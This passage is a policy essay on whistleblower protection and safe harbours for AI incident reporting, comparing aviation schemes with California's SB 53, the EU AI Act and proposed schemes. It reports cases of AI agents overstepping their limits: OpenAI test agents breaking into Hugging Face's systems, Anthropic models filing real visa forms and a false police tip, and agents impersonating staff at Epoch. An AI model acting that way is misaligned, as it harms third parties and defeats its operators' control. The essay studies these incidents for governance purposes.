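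Other developers have made less public. In survey answers collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic and xAI said they had whistleblowing policies but kept them private. Anthropic has since published a policy. According to AIWI, this policy covers only breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. AIWI said it was unclear how the published policy fits with Anthropic's other internal policies. The Future of Life Institute rated the quality of Meta's policy as reasonable but said Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of the company. The institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

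### How many stay silent

Staff may not believe these promises. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October survey by Movchan Agency in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept a concern to themselves in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54 per cent said they had done so more than once. When asked why, 42 per cent said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent said they feared losing equity, the company shares that make up much of many AI workers' pay.

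The 82 per cent is not a safe estimate of the rate at frontier developers. The question covered concerns about safety, capability *or* accuracy, so the figure also counts somebody who kept quiet about an inflated sales claim. "AI workers" is a broad label too, and people who have kept quiet about concerns at work may be more willing to answer such a survey. The reasons people gave are still informative, because a promise not to dismiss anyone would not remove either fear.

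A better test would survey only people who work at those developers. AIWI has worked with Coventry University to design an anonymous survey for staff at six of them, and plans to screen out impostors with questions that only insiders could answer. It promises to collect no metadata, but also says it will monitor metadata on how people complete the survey. It is difficult to confirm that respondents are insiders without learning their names. ASRS can check who its reporters are only because NASA receives their names and later returns them to the reporters.

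### Whistleblowers and the law

The best-known dispute began in 2024, when OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left the company and refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. He risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns internally and in public without fear of retaliation (The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, 2024). OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee, according to Axios'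 *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

A month later, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* says they alleged that OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff for taking concerns to federal regulators and made them waive their right to whistleblower awards. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* says that OpenAI insisted it had never barred such disclosures, and that it published its policy on raising concerns a few months later.

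Whistleblowers usually try their employer first. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites SEC data showing that three-quarters of the agency's whistleblower award recipients had first raised the matter internally. AIWI found the same in six cases with named whistleblowers. These figures leave out everyone whose employer listened, so they can't show how often internal channels work. But they suggest that a good internal channel would receive most warnings before a regulator did.

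Legal protection is weakest for employees who report a danger that breaks no rule. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cybersecurity evaluation. They say it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. American federal law protects officials who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but private-sector workers are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws protect only reports of lawbreaking.

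California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, goes somewhat further. It protects warnings about a danger, but only a catastrophic one, which Sayidali and colleagues put at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to OpenAI's policy, staff can also report breaches of the act itself to the state's attorney general. If a colleague of the invented engineer warned that test environments were routinely open to the internet, the warning might not be protected, because the known harm is forty unwanted orders of printer paper, even though the same open connection could contribute to a catastrophe.

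According to Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, the European Union's AI Act also requires protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI tells its staff that the EU's general whistleblowing rules cover current and former employees, job applicants and contractors, and protect reports of potential breaches of EU law, even where it is uncertain how the law applies. They protect going to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. Because the rules protect reports of legal breaches, a danger that breaks no law can still fall outside them. This gap narrows as the law puts more duties on developers, because neglecting a serious risk may then itself be a breach.

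The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close most of the gap in the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both were still proposals in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues wrote. The act would protect AI workers who reasonably believe they are disclosing a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken the law. It would cover internal as well as external reports, and stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. AI researchers disagree widely about what is dangerous, so courts would have to protect some warnings that turn out to be wrong, just as a pilot who reports a confusing chart needs protection even if the chart turns out to be fine.

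No statute makes retaliation easy to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither can most of her former colleagues, who have to decide whether to speak up themselves.

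### No settled procedures, licences or unions

Reason designed his tree for work with established procedures, but AI development has few. Methods change within months, and only a small number of people have done comparable work, so a jury applying the substitution test may have no normal practice to compare someone's actions with. Agreement was poor in the Spanish study even though hospitals have far more settled routines.

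Missing procedures weaken the case for punishing staff more than the case for protecting them. An engineer can't knowingly break a rule that nobody has written, and if the written rule is unworkable, Reason puts most of the blame elsewhere. She could still be reckless in ECRI's sense if she recognised the risk. A harder problem is that companies can rewrite their rules. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain danger thresholds. An employee who reports a breach of such a commitment may find that the company has already dropped it.

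The FAA's waiver of penalties matters to pilots because the FAA licenses them. Nobody licenses AI engineers, so a regulator has no comparable penalty to waive. Engineers fear losing their jobs, equity and reputations. An employer could write into its contracts that an honest report of one's own error will not affect employment or equity, much as British Airways limited its own power to discipline crews. But it cannot promise that other companies won't blacklist the person who reported.

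Unions and professional associations have also done much to make such promises credible. The Danish controllers' association got the law changed, and BLET publicly accuses freight railroads of breaking their word. Few AI engineers have a union. They do have scarce skills and press attention, which helped Kokotajlo keep his equity. But journalists are unlikely to defend someone who changed the wrong setting, so that person may need a representative more than Kokotajlo did.

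A company could also adopt the language of just culture and change very little. Symbolic fixes were common even in the American rail scheme, which had a regulator and unions watching. An AI developer could open a hotline and put up posters but still let the launch manager decide who was reckless. Publishing the policy makes this easier to spot but doesn't prevent it. Staff would learn more from a yearly summary of how many people reported their own errors, how many of them the company disciplined, and what it fixed as a result.

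## Should AI companies that disclose incidents be spared penalties?

Suppose the engineer reports the open connection and her employer treats her fairly. The company now knows that its agent placed forty orders on a real shop's website, and it has to decide whether to tell the shop, a regulator and other developers. Some proposals would encourage disclosure with a safe harbour, a legal promise that a qualifying report will not lead to specified penalties. Pilots already have such a promise from the FAA, but most of the AI proposals would protect a company instead of a person.

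A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude gains nothing and puts herself in danger, whereas an AI developer can profit from taking a risk. Skipping a safety check brings a launch forward, and much of any harm falls on outsiders. Losing her licence could end a pilot's career, but a large company can pay a fine and carry on. James Reason's questions about intention are also easier to apply to one engineer than to a large developer, where some of the thousands of employees may know about a danger that others have never heard of.

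### What a candid report could cost

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains why companies might avoid reporting incidents candidly. A candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew at the time and which safeguards fell short. Other developers need those details to prevent the next incident, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them to prove what the company knew and when. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that an AI safety group has already sued OpenAI over its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face's systems.

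De-identification would also protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. ASRS protects pilots partly by de-identifying their reports, which works because thousands of other pilots might have filed the same report. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so readers could often guess whose model a report described, even if the report didn't name the company.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends protecting developers from legal liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". Depending on how a legislature wrote it, this protection could merely stop people from suing a company over what it put in a report, or it could excuse the incident itself. The paper also suggests that developers pay a kind of bond before they join and get the money back in stages if they take part in good faith. The bond would give them a reason to report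 without taking anything away from the people they harmed.

Waiving fines alone would probably do little to encourage disclosure. California's SB 53 caps its penalties at $1 million per violation, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is unlikely to disclose an incident to avoid a fine that small. Lawsuits are a greater threat to it. A safe harbour strong enough to change its behaviour might therefore have to limit lawsuits, which would restrict the right of people it harmed to sue.

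One compromise is to protect the report but not the facts in it, as the FAA does with ASRS. Congress took a similar approach in a 2022 law on cyber-attacks against critical infrastructure. The law keeps a company's report to the government out of court, but a victim can still prove the case from other evidence.

### The airline that disclosed and kept flying

Aviation has also tried a safe harbour for companies. Under the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline that discovers it has broken a safety rule can tell the agency and receive a letter of correction instead of a fine. It must report the violation promptly, before the FAA finds out some other way. The violation must be inadvertent and must not suggest that the airline is unfit to operate. The airline must also stop the violation immediately upon discovery and make a lasting fix that satisfies the FAA.

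In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme to report that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s. It should have grounded the aircraft until it had inspected them, but it flew them on another 1,451 flights over nine days with an FAA supervisor's consent. Six of the aircraft turned out to have cracks. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, which held a hearing in April 2008, and the Transportation Department's inspector general testified that the FAA office had become too close to the airline. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

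The programme's conditions were sensible, and Southwest clearly broke one of them. The official responsible for enforcing that condition didn't do so, and nobody independent was checking. The public found out because two inspectors reported their own agency, so even a safe harbour for companies may depend on whistleblowers to expose its abuse. The scandal alone doesn't show that the programme did more harm than good, because that also depends on how many hazards other airlines disclosed and fixed.

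### What laws and proposals offer

SB 53 requires frontier AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the law's categories cover only incidents in which someone was hurt or a catastrophic risk became real. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a deadline of 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, and it defines such incidents by the harm that resulted.

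None of these laws waives penalties for a company that reports. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, which protects a developer from some embarrassment, but the state's attorney general can still seek penalties.

The thresholds leave out a lot. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026 from an AI governance think tank, notes that California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet theirs. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. The brief recommends that lawmakers:

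- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of serious cases
- make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is running it
- specify which data developers must preserve
- try out safe harbours for candid, early reports
- check that companies carry out their fixes and that the lessons reach the rest of the industry

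In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies issued voluntary guidance on AI incidents. As Hoefer describes it, the guidance covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It defines near misses separately and sets up channels for reporting both to the three agencies. It also advises companies to preserve evidence, look for root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. Hoefer mentions no waiver of penalties for companies that follow the guidance. A White House task force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and has put an official in charge of designing the disclosure process.

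In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a technology industry group whose members include Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a draft scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as a model and promises "learning rather than blame". According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. They would publish preliminary findings within 30 days "when appropriate" and report on repairs within 90. Honest mistakes would also be covered, because the draft says that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable".

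SAFE adopts ASRS's confidentiality but not its waiver of penalties. TinyFish, a newsletter, quotes the draft as saying that regulators and affected parties "retain their legal rights", and argues that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records members preserve for the exchange. An Nvidia executive told Axios there had been very little pushback. But Cybersecurity Dive points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies with the most to report, do not belong to the alliance.

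Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once filed an ASRS report after misunderstanding a clearance. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he argues that SAFE lacks a neutral public body like NASA because it would rely on participating organisations, with governments only as observers. He would keep reports confidential but publish the lessons by default, and he would not let the company involved decide alone whether publication is safe.

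| Arrangement | Who receives reports | Near misses | Protection for the company | What others learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State emergency office | Mostly excluded | No public-records requests, but penalties remain | A yearly anonymised summary, due from 2027 |
| EU AI Act | EU AI Office and national authorities | Excluded | No waiver | No routine sharing of lessons |
| SAFE (draft) | The exchange | Some included | Confidentiality, but no waiver | Preliminary findings when appropriate, plus recommendations |
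| GovAI's proposals | Regulators | Included | Trial safe harbours | Lessons shared across the industry |

A single scheme may not do everything in the table. Wei and Heim found that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare, and they suggest running separate ones. A voluntary scheme like the FAA's, which Shrishak proposed for AI in 2023, would collect lessons, while reports from the public could prompt regulators to audit a company. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, also favour combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. Under that model, developers would have to report serious harm whatever the consequences for them, and a safe harbour would protect those that report near misses nobody else is likely to notice.

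### Would a safe harbour have helped in 2026?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing entered Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data and credentials. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the timeline. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages it should not have been able to send. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the May finding was, and testing resumed. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and had told Hugging Face and the public by the next day.

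A safe harbour could hardly have sped up OpenAI's disclosure once the company understood what had happened. The harmful delay came earlier, when staff had seen warning signs but the right leaders hadn't understood them. OpenAI says it is still reviewing why. There is no indication that fear kept anyone quiet, so while better protection for staff might have helped, a simple rule about whom to tell might have helped too.

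The case also shows that the FAA's word "inadvertent" is hard to apply to a company. If a regulator counts only what senior leaders knew, companies have a reason to keep their leaders ignorant. If it counts anything that any employee knew, few large companies will qualify. It would be fairer to ask whether the company had a working channel that could have carried the team's observation in May to the people making decisions in July.

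Anthropic's disclosures in October concerned milder incidents. According to Hoefer, a model that was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form submitted the real one on a State Department website after the practice copy failed to load. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to. So secrecy sometimes suits the affected organisation as well as the developer, as long as the organisation knows what happened.

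Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. ABC News reports that its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Whoever wrote them probably just didn't think of forms, which Reason would treat as an honest error. The substitution test is rather weak when applied to a company, though, because if every comparable developer would have left the same gap, that may only mean the whole industry is careless.

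The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". A deadline that starts at discovery, like California's, would not count those 72 days and so would reward companies for not looking. The FAA's ten-day limit for pilots is better because it can also start when the pilot *should* have noticed. Anthropic's nine days would narrowly meet that limit counting from discovery, but the company would have to explain why it took 72 days to notice.

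Quicker detection is possible. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, spotted unusual data transfers during one of its evaluations on 28 July and says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. But a single supervised evaluation is easier to monitor than a large company's everyday use of its models.

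Companies can also miss incidents when they do look. Anthropic disclosed three intrusions in July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. Infosecurity Magazine reports that this search missed a fourth, from January, which the company disclosed in September after searching 481 million transcripts. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, an outside firm involved in the evaluations, had noticed anything odd before 23 July. The office said that Anthropic's earlier reply had not addressed the question. When disclosure is voluntary, the company decides which questions to answer, which is a good argument for the independent investigations GovAI wants.

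A safe harbour only for frontier AI developers might not cover the outside firms that test their models, although those firms can also cause and discover incidents. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* is a first-hand account of three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated staff, without accessing private data. The events took place during a third-party alignment evaluation and involved another company, Trajectory Labs.

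None of these disclosures came with a promise of immunity. OpenAI published six more incidents in September under its own new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). That weakens the claim that companies will stay silent unless the law protects them, but does not refute it, because outsiders cannot count the incidents companies kept to themselves. Hugging Face had already announced its intrusion when OpenAI came forward, so OpenAI's disclosure in that case is weak evidence of candour. Anthropic's disclosure of the false police tip is stronger evidence. The police system had marked the tip as spam and never passed it to detectives, so Anthropic could probably have said nothing.

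### Terms for a trial

Since the need for a safe harbour is uncertain, GovAI's suggestion of a trial seems about right. A trial could start with near misses and waive only the regulator's penalties. The FAA does not waive penalties for pilots after an accident, and a similar rule would have excluded OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face but probably covered the false tip. The report could be inadmissible in court, but the underlying logs should remain available to anyone with a claim. That would make some companies more cautious about what they record, so the law would also have to specify which logs they must keep.

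The Southwest case suggests two further conditions. The company should stop the activity at once, and someone other than the official who accepted its report should confirm that it has stopped. The company should also have to tell affected organisations promptly, even if the public report comes later or leaves out their names. The shop that received forty false orders can't check its systems or claim its costs if it never learns where the orders came from.

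A last condition would protect the people named in the report. A company seeking leniency has an incentive to blame one employee, because that makes the rest of the organisation look sound. It should therefore lose its safe harbour if it punishes staff for honest errors described in the report. Otherwise the engineer who left the connection open could lose her job over a report that saved her employer a fine.
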